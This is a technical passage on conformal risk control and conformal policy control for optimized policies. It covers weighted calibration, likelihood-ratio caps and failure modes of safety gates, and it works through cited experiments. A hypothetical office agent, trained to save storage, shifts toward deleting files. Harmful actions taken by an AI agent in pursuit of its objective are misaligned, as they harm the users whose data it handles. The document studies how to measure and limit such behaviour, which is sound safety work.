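| 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 19 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 750 | 0.2% | 38 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 438 | 0.4% | 76 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 121 | 1.6% | 304 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 20 | 9.1% | 1,900 |

At N = 100, the new example alone can contribute 100/1,100, or 9.1%, of the total weight, so no single threshold can certify a tolerance of 5%. A gate with a separate threshold for each action could still execute actions with lower weights, but it would have to stop about 48% of the policy's proposals regardless of their learned cost. Just 19 harmless examples drawn from the best-of-100 policy itself would give the same guarantee. Reusing old labels adds no expense and causes no new harm, but after strong optimization each old label contributes much less to the guarantee than a fresh one.

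The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026), which assumes known weights, says the same of its own bound. This limitation matters more when the effective sample is small. If harm is unrelated to the weights and the true rate is 5%, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 effective examples and about 4.9 points with 20.

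An effective sample size computed from the observed weights can also be badly wrong. In the earlier example, action b occurs in one episode in 1,000 under the old policy and in half of episodes under the new one, so a set of 492 old episodes probably contains no b. If the new policy otherwise behaves as before, the observed weights are then all about 0.5, and the formula gives a full effective sample of 492. The true mean squared weight is about 250, which would make the effective size about 2. The weighted rule is still safe because it includes the new example's own weight in the total. When the policy proposes b, that weight is 500, or 67% of the total, so the gate stops the action.

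### Long episodes

The problem is worse for agents that take many steps, because the weight of an episode is the product of the ratios at its steps. Suppose the mean squared ratio at each step is 1.1, whatever happened earlier. This is a mild change, because the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.32 around its mean of 1. The mean squares multiply, so after 50 steps the mean squared weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and 1,000 recorded episodes are worth eight or nine. For a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) is a step. If the mean squared ratio is 1.01 per token, the mean squared weight is about 145 for a reply of 500 tokens.

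Researchers who train language models on data from older versions of the model face the same difficulty. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026) shows that the mean squared weight can grow exponentially with sequence length. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes how small changes in the probability of each token compound until a few samples dominate a training update, a problem called the curse of the horizon. Training algorithms often clip large weights, which makes updates more stable but introduces bias.

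Clipping is more dangerous in a safety test because the largest weights belong to the actions that the new policy has made much more likely. In the earlier best-of-16 example, 14.9% of the executed actions are harmful, but clipping the weights at 5 would lower the estimate to 7.6%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes the same trade-off for bounds that use a known, limited likelihood ratio, where large ratios require more calibration data and truncating them usually biases the estimated risk. Capping the policy's own probabilities avoids this bias because the capped policy's weights are exact.

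### Predicting outcomes before the policy acts

A hospital may want to know how a patient would fare under a new treatment policy before that policy has chosen a treatment. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. A contextual bandit is a setting with one context, one action and one outcome. "Off-policy" means that the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

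Their method produces a range of likely outcomes from the context alone. Since the action is still unknown, the ratio of action probabilities is no longer the right weight. They use the ratio of the outcome's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, averaging over the actions that each policy might take. Computing this ratio requires a model of how actions lead to outcomes, so the weights are no longer exact. If ŵ is the estimated weight and w the true one, the chance that the range misses the true outcome is at most

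$$\alpha+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big|\hat w-w\big| .$$

A gate that waits for the proposed action avoids this extra term, because it can use the exact action probabilities.

In a simulation with four actions and a target of 90%, Taufiq and colleagues moved the new policy away from the old one in two steps. Coverage without weights fell from 90% to 87% and then to 85%. With exact weights it stayed at 90%, and with estimated weights it was 90%, 90% and 91%. Weighted calibration made better use of their imperfect outcome model than simulating outcomes directly from it, which gave only 87% coverage at the larger shift.

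They then used data on website recommendations, where the unweighted method became too cautious as the policies moved apart. Its coverage rose from 91% to 96%, while the weighted method's coverage stayed between 89% and 91%, so reweighting can loosen a gate as well as tighten it.

### When the policy depends on the calibration data

So far, the new policy has not depended on the calibration examples. But it can in protein design, where a laboratory may have only a hundred labelled sequences and want to use all of them both to train the model that proposes the next sequence and to calibrate it. This is the feedback covariate shift described earlier, which Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) formalized in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*.

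A small example shows why the ordinary weights fail. Suppose π₀ chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. The developer observes one action and trains a policy that repeats it with probability 0.9. The new policy then takes an action. Suppose one of the two actions is A and the other is B, but we don't know which came first. The order "A, then B" has probability 0.5 × 0.1, and so does "B, then A", so each action is equally likely to be the new one. But if A came first, the ordinary weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B, which give the new action B only 10% of the total weight instead of 50%. These weights don't account for the fact that the policy would have favoured B if B had been in the data instead of A.

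Fannjiang and colleagues correct the weights by asking, for each example i, what policy the training procedure would have produced if example i and the new example had traded places. The weight is that policy's probability of proposing example i, divided by the original probability. Since the new example's label is unknown, they repeat the calculation for every possible label. This generally requires retraining the model for each combination of example and label, but for some simple models, such as ridge regression, n + 1 fits are enough.

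They tested this on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, all of which another group had already measured. In each trial they trained a model on 96, 192 or 384 variants and sampled a new one, favoring variants with higher predicted brightness. For blue fluorescence, coverage never exceeded 92.4% in any setting (2,000 trials each) against a target of 90%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But with strong optimization and few training examples, many intervals covered the entire range of possible brightness and were therefore uninformative. The ordinary weights usually gave even wider intervals here, so ignoring the feedback doesn't always make the intervals too narrow.

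A developer with more data can avoid the swaps by training the policy on one part and calibrating on another. The policy is then fixed before calibration, so the ordinary weights are correct again. Fannjiang and colleagues did this with measurements of more than eight million variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy, keeping 10,000 for calibration in each trial. Coverage was close to 90% at every strength of optimization, but at the highest strength, more than 17% of the proposed sequences received an infinitely wide interval. A gate would have to stop any action that received such an interval.

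### Many rounds of feedback

After several rounds, the calibration set contains examples from several policies, each trained on the results of the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) handle this case in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. They return to the question behind the original proof: given the unordered collection of examples, how likely is each one to be the newest? If f is the joint probability of seeing the examples in a particular order, the answer is

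$$P(\text{example } i \text{ is newest})=\frac{\text{sum of } f \text{ over all orders that end with } i}{\text{sum of } f \text{ over all orders}} .$$

Under exchangeability, every order of the n + 1 examples is equally likely, so each example has probability 1/(n + 1) of being the test point. Without exchangeability, weights computed from the probabilities of the different orders replace these equal weights, and the conformal bound holds for any joint distribution that has a density. The probability of a label given its input doesn't depend on when the example appeared, so it cancels from the weights, leaving only the policies' action probabilities.

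Suppose a design program first proposes variant A with probability 0.8, or B or C with probability 0.1 each. In each later round, it proposes the next letter with probability 0.8 (A follows C) and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. After three rounds, the collection contains one A, one B and one C, which could have been proposed in six possible orders.

| Order | Probability | Newest variant |
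|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | C |
| B, A, C | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | C |
| B, C, A | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | A |
| C, B, A | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | A |
| C, A, B | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064 | B |
| A, C, B | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 | B |

The probabilities add up to 0.650, and the orders that end with C account for 0.513 of that. The weights are therefore 79% for C, 11% for B and 10% for A, compared with a third each under exchangeability.

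The number of orders grows too fast to calculate the weights exactly. Even if the first 32 examples are independent draws from one policy, which allows many orders to be grouped together, five further rounds produce about 52 million terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using only the most recent rounds. With two rounds, the number of terms falls to about 1,300, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies. Their later paper on policy control instead treats all the past policies as a single mixture, so computation time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. Other work uses Sinkhorn's algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a matrix, for the same purpose.

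The 2024 experiments suggest that the approximation is good enough in small problems. On the fluorescent proteins, starting from 32 examples, the two-round approximation kept coverage above the target in all five rounds, while the ordinary method and the single-round method of Fannjiang and colleagues both fell below it. With a neural network and ten rounds, approximations that used three or four recent rounds also met the target, but some intervals were infinitely wide. In a third set, a model repeatedly chose the data points where its predictions were most uncertain, and the three-round version maintained coverage over 70 steps.

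These tests concerned prediction accuracy, not the rate of harmful actions, and the models were far smaller than a language model. The infinite intervals again show the limits of reweighting. Prinster and colleagues kept the intervals finite without losing coverage by limiting how strongly the model favoured particular queries, which restricts the shift itself.

### Bayesian optimization with a learned ratio

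Bayesian optimization searches for the best input to an expensive process, such as the molecule that binds most strongly to a receptor. A statistical model predicts the results of possible experiments, and an acquisition function scores how useful each would be. The search runs the highest-scoring experiment, adds the result to the data and repeats. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2023) changes the acquisition function to favour experiments whose outcomes the model can predict reliably.

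Their method needs the likelihood ratio between the inputs that the search would propose and the inputs already tested. The search finds its proposals by following gradients, so their distribution has no formula. Stanton and colleagues therefore train a classifier to tell sampled proposals from past inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being a proposal, then q/(1 − q) is proportional to the likelihood ratio, which is enough because weighted calibration uses only the relative sizes of the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues used the same technique earlier in the wing-section test, where coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%.

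However, the acquisition function depends on the likelihood ratio, which in turn depends on the proposals that the acquisition function leads to. Stanton and colleagues start with a ratio of 1 everywhere, sample proposals, update the classifier and repeat. They acknowledge that the theory available to them did not cover data gathered by such a search, so the method has no formal guarantee.

The tests used two artificial functions with 20 inputs each. For standard Bayesian optimization, coverage looked reasonable on randomly held-out data but varied widely on the experiments the search chose. The conformal version's coverage stayed close to its target on both, and it found solutions that were about as good.

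### Choosing a policy by its bound

The guarantee covers only a policy chosen without looking at the calibration set. A developer who can estimate the risk of any policy from old data will want to compare many policies and deploy the best one that passes. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend a version of this, in which the designer looks at the intervals for several strengths of optimization and picks an acceptable one. Choosing a policy this way introduces the selection bias described earlier, even if the weights are exact.

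Suppose π₀ takes 20 types of action equally often, and 5% of the actions of each type are harmful. The calibration set contains 50 examples of each type. Each of the 20 candidate policies takes only one type of action, so its weight is 20 on the 50 matching examples and zero on the rest. The learned cost can't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, so the gate must either pass all of a candidate's actions or stop all of them.

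With a tolerance of 2%, a candidate passes only if none of its 50 examples is harmful, since 20/1,020 is just under 2%. A candidate passes by luck 7.7% of the time. For a candidate chosen in advance, the expected violation rate is 7.7% of 5%, or about 0.4%, well within the tolerance. But the chance that at least one of the 20 candidates passes is about 80%. Even though the weights are exact and every individual bound is correct, a developer who deploys a candidate that passes has an expected violation rate of 80% of 5%, or about 4%, twice the tolerance.

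Prinster and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between a "descriptive" use of conformal methods, which assesses a given policy, and a "prescriptive" use, which selects one. Feedback weights allow a policy to depend on the data, but computing them is circular. It requires knowing which policy the developer would have chosen for each rearrangement of the data, and that choice depends on bounds that depend on the weights. Stanton and colleagues ran into the same kind of circularity.

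Two simple remedies are available, and both need more data. The developer can give each of the 20 candidates a tolerance of 0.1%, so that their expected violation rates add up to at most 2%. In this example that requires at least 19,980 calibration examples, compared with 980 for a single candidate. Alternatively, the developer can choose a candidate using half of the data and calibrate its gate on the other half. With 500 examples left for calibration, the new example's share of the weight is 20/520, or 3.8%. That is above the 2% tolerance, so the gate would have to stop every action.

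## Letting calibration choose how far the new policy may go

A developer who tests twenty unrelated policies on one calibration set has twenty chances to pass an unsafe one by luck. Conformal policy control, a method from Prinster and colleagues, reduces this problem by placing the candidates on a single path from the reference policy π₀ to the optimized policy π and using the calibration set to choose how far along the path to go. Neighbouring policies on the path are nearly identical, so they tend to pass or fail together. The method requires π₀ to be safe, with a true violation rate of at most α.

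### A cap on the likelihood ratio

The path has one parameter, β, which limits how far the new policy can raise an action's probability above that of π₀:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)=\frac{\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)}{\psi(\beta)} ,$$

where ψ(β) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an office agent can archive an old file, share it with the team or delete it, and only deletion is harmful. The reference policy takes these actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Training the agent to save storage space changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With β = 2, the three numerators are 0.2, 0.18 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

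| β | Archive | Share | Delete (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 10/3 | 37.5% | 56.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| no cap (50 or more) | 20% | 30% | 50% |

At β = 2/9, the smallest of the three likelihood ratios, the capped policy is the same as π₀. When β is at least 50, the largest ratio, it is the same as π. In between, the final ratio can exceed β, up to a limit of β/ψ(β), because dividing by ψ(β) raises every probability. At β = 2, for example, deletion is five times as likely as under π₀.

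The cap depends only on the two policies' probabilities, not on the learned cost, so it limits a harmful action even when that action's learned cost is low. A gate could let such an action through. But the cap also restrains harmless actions that π₀ rarely takes. Suppose instead that sharing is the harmful action, deletion is harmless and α is 10%. Then β can be at most 0.25, which leaves deletion at 1.1%, even though training favoured it most.

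### Raising the cap until the test fails

To choose β, the developer labels n actions from π₀ and reweights them for each possible cap, with weights wᵢ(β) equal to the capped policy's probability of the action divided by π₀'s. For a 0-or-1 loss, the chosen cap is

$$\hat\beta=\max\Big\{\beta:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(\beta')L_i+w_{\max}(\beta')}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(\beta')+w_{\max}(\beta')}\le\alpha\ \text{ for every }\beta'\le\beta\Big\}.$$

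This is the weighted test from the previous section with two changes. First, the formula uses w_max, the largest weight any action could have, because the developer has to choose the cap before the policy proposes its next action. Second, a cap passes only if every smaller cap also passes, so the search starts at the smallest cap, raises the cap β step by step and stops at the first failure.

Suppose the developer of the office agent has 1,000 labelled actions in the expected proportions, 900 archived, 90 shared and 10 deleted, and α is 5%. For caps between 2/9 and 10/3, the weights are proportional to 2/9 for an archived file and β for a shared or deleted one. The test is then

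$$\frac{11\beta}{200+101\beta}\le 0.05 ,$$

where the 11 counts the ten deletions and the hypothetical new one. The largest passing cap is 1.68, and the capped policy deletes 4.6% of files.

An unlucky calibration set can still lead to a higher violation rate. With six deletions instead of ten, and the same 90 shared files, the cap would be 3.77 and the violation rate 7.0%. About 13% of calibration sets of this size contain six deletions or fewer. With 14 deletions, the cap would be 1.02 and the violation rate 3.4%.

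The safety test in HC-RLHF can only accept or reject a policy, and it would almost certainly reject one that deletes half of all files. Policy control instead returns a restrained version of the same policy. A developer can also change α later without retraining, since only the cap changes.

### Why ordinary conformal risk control can fail here

The original conformal proof requires a monotone loss. Raising a gate's threshold λ never reduces the harm in an episode, but raising the cap β can reduce it, because it changes the mix of actions.

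If sharing were the harmful action, the violation rate in the table's sharing column would rise from 9% to 56.3% as β goes from 2/9 to 10/3, then fall to 30% without a cap. At first, a higher β makes both sharing and deletion more common and archiving less common. Above 10/3, sharing has reached its full value of 0.3 in the numerator and only deletion keeps growing, so the proportion of shared files falls.

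With a tolerance of 35%, caps below 1.27 would be safe, those between 1.27 and about 36 unsafe, and those above 36 safe again. Ordinary conformal risk control chooses the most permissive setting that passes, even if stricter settings fail. This would be harmless if the developer knew the true rates, but when the rates are estimated, each separate range of settings adds another chance for an unsafe setting to pass by luck.

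*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* works out how bad this can get, using a counterexample from the original paper on conformal risk control. One setting is perfectly safe, and m others all have the same violation rate p, which is above α. Their errors on the calibration set are independent of one another. If q is the chance that an unsafe setting passes, the ordinary rule's expected violation rate is

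$$p\,\big(1-(1-q)^m\big).$$

In the earlier example with 100 labelled actions per candidate, p was 8%, α was 5% and q was about 9%. The expected rate is 0.7% with one unsafe setting, 5.2% with eleven and 6.8% with twenty. The rule fails once there are enough settings, and the number needed to make it fail grows roughly exponentially with the size of the calibration set.

Searching from the safe end solves this problem. The search leaves the safe setting only if the next one passes, so the expected rate stays at 0.7% or less no matter how many settings lie beyond it. When the rule chooses a setting λ that changes the loss, as a gate does, Prinster and colleagues call it generalized conformal risk control. For monotone losses, it gives the same answer as the ordinary rule.

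But even this search doesn't guarantee a rate of at most α, as Prinster and colleagues prove with three examples and four settings. The table gives the examples' losses for a tolerance of 2/3.

| Example | Safest setting | Second | Third | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Two of the three examples form the calibration set, and the third is new. With the new example's loss counted as 1, a setting passes if the two calibration losses add up to at most 1.

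- If A is new, every setting passes for B and C. The rule chooses the boldest, where A's loss is 1.
- If B is new, the boldest setting fails for A and C. The rule chooses the third, where B's loss is 1.
- If C is new, the third setting fails for A and B. The rule chooses the second, where C's loss is 1.

The new example's loss is always 1, above the tolerance of 2/3. The choice changes with which example is missing, and it always gives the missing example its highest loss.

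### Stability instead of monotonicity

The counterexample suggests a repair. If replacing one calibration example barely changed the chosen setting, the choice could hardly depend on which example is missing. Statisticians call this property stability. Prinster and colleagues use it to prove that generalized conformal risk control satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha+K\varepsilon .$$

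Here ε is the average change in λ̂ when one calibration example replaces another, and K is the most that any example's loss can change per unit of λ. The theorem assumes exchangeable examples, bounded losses and a safe setting at which no example's loss exceeds α. If the developer knows K, they can offset the extra term by setting a stricter tolerance.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a more general guarantee that covers any calibration procedure unaffected by the order of the data. It compares the real procedure, which uses n examples, with an imaginary one that also uses the new example. Suppose leaving out one example raises the average loss by at most s. Then if the imaginary procedure keeps the expected loss at or below α − s, the real one keeps it at or below α. For monotone losses s is zero, which recovers the original guarantee.

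The size of s depends on the shape of the average loss. If the loss changes smoothly and its average crosses α once, steeply, removing one example can't move the crossing far, and s shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the average stays close to α over a wide range of settings, removing one example can move the chosen setting a long way.

Angelopoulos estimated s by recomputing it on resampled calibration data. In one test, an image classifier answered only when its confidence was high enough, with a target of 90% accuracy on the images it answered. The estimate of s from 1,000 images was 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. In a test on marking tumours in medical images, where the loss was the share of marked pixels that were wrong, the estimate of s was about 0.00007. These results suggest that the correction is often negligible. But Angelopoulos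 has no proof that the resampled estimate is reliable, so the corrected procedure is not fully guaranteed either.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* avoids stability altogether. It assumes independent examples, a list of m possible settings and a safest setting whose expected loss is at most α. For losses between 0 and 1, the ordinary rule then exceeds α by at most

$$D(m,n)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}} .$$

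The developer can calculate this number, D, in advance and subtract it from the tolerance, provided that the safest setting also meets the stricter limit. With 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. It falls below one point only with about 31,700 examples, so a 1% tolerance needs at least that many, whereas a monotone loss needs 99.

The paper also proves that for some distributions the ordinary rule exceeds the tolerance by an amount of this order. A sharper proof therefore can't remove the term, though a different rule might. For reweighted data, D grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the required sample grows with the square of that weight. A largest weight of 5, as for deletion at β = 2, would raise the required sample from 31,700 examples to about 790,000.

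One experiment used a pretrained model that finds objects in photographs, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 thresholds and a 33% target for a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for reporting too many. The ordinary rule's average loss was close to the target, but the loss exceeded it in 48% of random splits. Subtracting D reduced that share to 1% and raised the average number of reported objects from 5.1 to 8.7. The exact guarantee probably didn't apply, because it required a threshold with an expected loss of at most about 29%, and the safest threshold had an expected loss of about 32%.

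### The guarantee for a capped policy

The bound with K doesn't suit a 0-or-1 harm label, because such a loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a single threshold and no reasonable K describes it. Policy control avoids this problem because changing β changes only the probabilities of the actions, not whether each one is harmful. Prinster and colleagues prove that multiplying β by some factor changes each action's probability by at most that factor. In the table, raising β from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5, raises the probability of deletion from 5% to 9.1%, a factor of 1.8. The cap itself ensures this smoothness, so the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how harm varies.

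The proof follows the original one with the weights added.

1. Imagine a cap β* computed from all n + 1 examples, including the new one. Like β̂, it is the largest cap for which every smaller cap also passes.
2. The rule for β̂ assumes the worst loss and the largest weight for the new example, so β̂ is never above β*.
3. Take any cap up to β* that depends on the n + 1 examples only as an unordered collection. The expected loss under that cap is a weighted average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α.
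4. The actual cap β̂ also depends on which of the examples is the new one. Stability limits how much it can vary for this reason, and smoothness limits how much that variation changes the policy.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{new}}]\ \le\ \alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon ,$$

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is now the average relative change in β̂ when one calibration example replaces another. With a 0-or-1 loss and α = 5%, an ε of 1% gives a bound of 5.95%, and an ε of 10% gives 14.5%.

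The theorem and its proof rest on these assumptions:

- The reference policy's true violation rate is at most α.
- Losses lie between 0 and B.
- The reference, optimized and capped policies all give positive probability to the same actions, and the developer can compute those probabilities.
- The optimized policy's training data are separate from the calibration data.
- The distribution of contexts stays the same, and so does the way the world responds to an action.
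- At least one cap passes the test. The developer can check this by testing π₀ itself, and deploys π₀ if it fails.
- The weights are exact.
- The cap is stable, with a known or acceptably small ε.

Stability is the hardest assumption to judge in advance. In the example with 1,000 labelled actions, replacing one of the ten deletions with an archived file raises the cap β̂ from 1.68 to 2.00, or 19%. Replacing an archived file with a shared one changes it by less than 1%. Most replacements have an effect about that small or smaller, so the average change is modest. With only 100 labelled actions, one of them a deletion, replacing that deletion would almost triple the cap, from 0.69 to 2.02. A single label can therefore determine how far the policy moves when harm is rare and the calibration set is small.

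The implementation also departs from the theorem, so the multi-round experiments test a close variant of the theorem's procedure. From the second round on, the implementation approximates the weights with the mixture described earlier. Prinster and colleagues also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of proposed actions, which can miss a rare action with a higher weight.

### Running the capped policy

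For a language model, adding up the numerators over every possible reply to find ψ(β) is impossible. Rejection sampling makes this unnecessary. The system draws an action from π and executes it with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}\Big).$$

Otherwise it discards the action and draws again. With β = 2, the office agent accepts every proposal to archive, 60% of proposals to share and 4% of proposals to delete. It accepts about 40% of proposals overall, so it needs 2.5 draws on average. The executed actions have exactly the capped policy's distribution.

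The system can also draw from π₀ and keep an action with probability min(1, π/(βπ₀)). When β is small, this accepts a larger share of draws than sampling from π. At β = 2/9, it accepts every draw from π₀, while sampling from π would accept only 22%. At β = 5, the rates are 11% from π₀ and 55% from π. For intermediate values of β, Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing from a mixture of the two.

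Long outputs can require too many draws. The ratios multiply over the tokens, so most replies from a strongly optimized model may have ratios far above the cap, and the system would discard nearly all of them. As a fallback, Prinster and colleagues offer a Markov chain method that compares each proposal only with the current action. Its output approaches the capped distribution as the chain runs longer, so stopping early adds an error that the theorem doesn't cover.

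### Medical answers: a test of the search rule

The first of four experiments tests generalized conformal risk control on medical questions. The model that answers the questions never changes, so the experiment doesn't test policy control. The questions, about 4,850 in total, come from four public datasets. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by checking it against a reference answer. A filter removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

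This loss isn't monotone. Suppose an answer contains a false claim with a score of 0.9 and two true claims with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A strict filter keeps only the false claim, so the loss is 100%. Relaxing the filter adds the true claims one at a time, and the loss falls to 50% and then to 33%.

Prinster and colleagues used 70% of the questions for calibration, tried 200 thresholds and 20 tolerances between 0.5% and 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. Their rule kept the share of false claims at or below the tolerance every time, and it retained at least as many true claims as two alternatives, often many more. One alternative made each answer's loss monotone by replacing it with the worst value at any stricter threshold. The other was Learn then Test, which is more conservative partly because it is designed to give a high-probability guarantee.

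This experiment's tolerances are the closest of the four to those a developer might set for harm. But the theorem offers little support for the result, because the share of false claims jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, so K would have to be very large. The model that wrote the answers also produced the labels, although it had reference answers to check against.

### Active learning with a tolerance of 20%

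In active learning, a model chooses which examples to have labelled next. Prinster and colleagues tested policy control in this setting on three public datasets: the movements of a robot arm, the noise of aircraft wing sections and the use of medical services. The optimized policy favoured examples on which the model's predictions were most uncertain. None of the datasets has a safety constraint, so the researchers created one by making examples with unusual combinations of features more likely to be marked infeasible. The most uncertain examples tended to be the unusual ones, so the objective conflicted with the constraint.

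Each run started with 48 records from a mostly feasible region and added ten more, one at a time. Policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% tolerance on all three datasets while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without control, perhaps because infeasible records had noisier measurements.

The calibration set began with only about ten of the 48 records, and each new record had a 50% chance of being added. With ten records, the method can't certify a rate below 1/11, or 9%, even if none of the choices in the set are infeasible. A cap chosen from so few labels can also be very unstable, so the theorem's extra term may have been large. The control achieved in these runs is evidence of how the method typically behaves on easy constraints, more than a demonstration of the bound.

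### Comparison with a conservative optimizer

Policy control takes the tolerated violation rate as an input. Conservative optimization methods also keep a new policy close to a trusted one or away from risky regions, but they do so through settings such as a penalty weight, which have no direct connection to a violation rate. A developer who wants a rate below 5% therefore has to find suitable values by trial and error, and the trials can cause harm.

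In an appendix, Prinster and colleagues compare the two approaches on a search for the highest point of a two-dimensional test function with a forbidden region. The baseline was a Bayesian optimization method that learns the forbidden region with a classifier. The safe policy was a bell-shaped distribution placed mostly inside the permitted region but away from the best point. They ran the baseline at sampling temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 to imitate a developer tuning it, then ran each version again under policy control with α = 0.4.

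The baseline's violation rate was above 40% at every temperature. Lowering the temperature seemed to reduce the rate slightly in the early rounds, but not enough. With policy control, the rate stayed well below 40%, and the search found solutions that were about as good or slightly better. The baseline did not take the tolerance as an input, so the experiment mainly shows that tuning the temperature was not a substitute for calibration. A developer could also have tuned other settings. The two approaches can be used together, as they were here, since the baseline supplied the optimized policy that the cap restrained.

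### Sequence design and very loose tolerances

In the hardest test of policy control, a small language model designed sequences to score well on an Ehrlich function, an artificial test problem that imitates protein design. Each sequence has 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, and its score depends on how completely it contains four hidden patterns of four symbols each. A sequence is infeasible if it contains certain forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols, like a protein that a cell can't produce.

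Prinster and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm that produced about 100,000 scored sequences. They trained a model with 14 million parameters on pairs in which one sequence improved on the other, and used it as the safe policy. They then trained this model for 20 more rounds with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better sequence in each pair. They chose this method because earlier work had found that it produces many infeasible sequences.

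Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. With control, it followed the chosen tolerance, and the scores still improved over the rounds. At tolerances above 0.6, the controlled policies did slightly better than the uncontrolled one. Prinster and colleagues suggest that the controlled policies wasted fewer evaluations on sequences that could not score.

A tolerance of 0.6 allows three in five proposals to be infeasible, which is far looser than any reasonable limit on harm. An infeasible sequence earns nothing, so avoiding it helps the objective, whereas a harmful action can itself help the objective. The office agent deletes files because deletion saves the most space, and capping deletion at 5% gives up most of that gain.

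## High-probability control when policies are updated repeatedly

Conformal policy control keeps the violation rate near the tolerance only on average over calibration sets. If four calibration sets in five lead to a violation rate of 1% and the fifth leads to 21%, the average meets a 5% tolerance, but one developer in five deploys a policy whose violation rate is more than four times the tolerance.

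Repeated updates give the bad outcome more chances to occur. A developer who retrains and recalibrates ten times, with an independent calibration set each time, has an 89% chance of deploying a 21% policy at least once. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, point out that a guarantee in expectation strictly requires recalibrating before every new example. If the developer calibrates less often, one unusual calibration set affects every action until the next calibration. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 10% would exclude such a method.

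### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, obtain such a guarantee by treating the choice of a policy as a series of statistical tests. The developer lists the candidates in advance, which can be thresholds for a gate or whole policies. For each candidate, the hypothesis to reject is that its violation rate is above α. If k of n labelled actions are harmful, the p-value is

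$$p=P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k\big),$$

the chance of seeing k or fewer harmful actions if the true rate were exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate is safe.

If twenty unsafe candidates are each tested at level δ, at least one is likely to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the usual remedy is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of passing at least one unsafe candidate. The Bonferroni correction does this by testing each of the twenty at level δ/20.

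With 500 labelled actions per candidate and a tolerance of 5%, the conformal formula allows 24 harmful actions. A single test with δ = 10% allows 18, and a Bonferroni correction for twenty candidates lowers this to 12. This stricter limit guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes is safe. The developer can then deploy whichever passing candidate earns the highest reward on the same data without losing the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't require the loss to be monotone.

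Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division by twenty. The developer orders the candidates without looking at the calibration data, usually from safest to riskiest, then tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, which has probability at most δ. Each candidate can therefore pass with up to 18 harmful actions instead of 12, but one early failure ends the search. Policy control also searches from the safe end, but without a margin for the failure probability δ, so its guarantee holds only in expectation.

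The p-values are valid only if the examples are drawn independently from the distribution that the deployed policy will produce. The binomial formula applies to n independent trials with the same chance of harm. If the labelled actions came from π₀ and the candidate is π, the formula tests π₀ instead of π.

### Weighted tests

Almeida and colleagues adapt the tests to a known shift by multiplying each loss by its likelihood ratio. The average weighted loss under the old distribution equals the average loss under the new one, so a valid test of the weighted loss is also a valid test of the new loss. The binomial formula no longer applies, because a harmful action with weight 5 now counts as 5, so they use a betting test instead. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each example that its loss will be below α. If the true rate is above α, the bets lose money on average, so the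 probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence of safety at δ = 5%.

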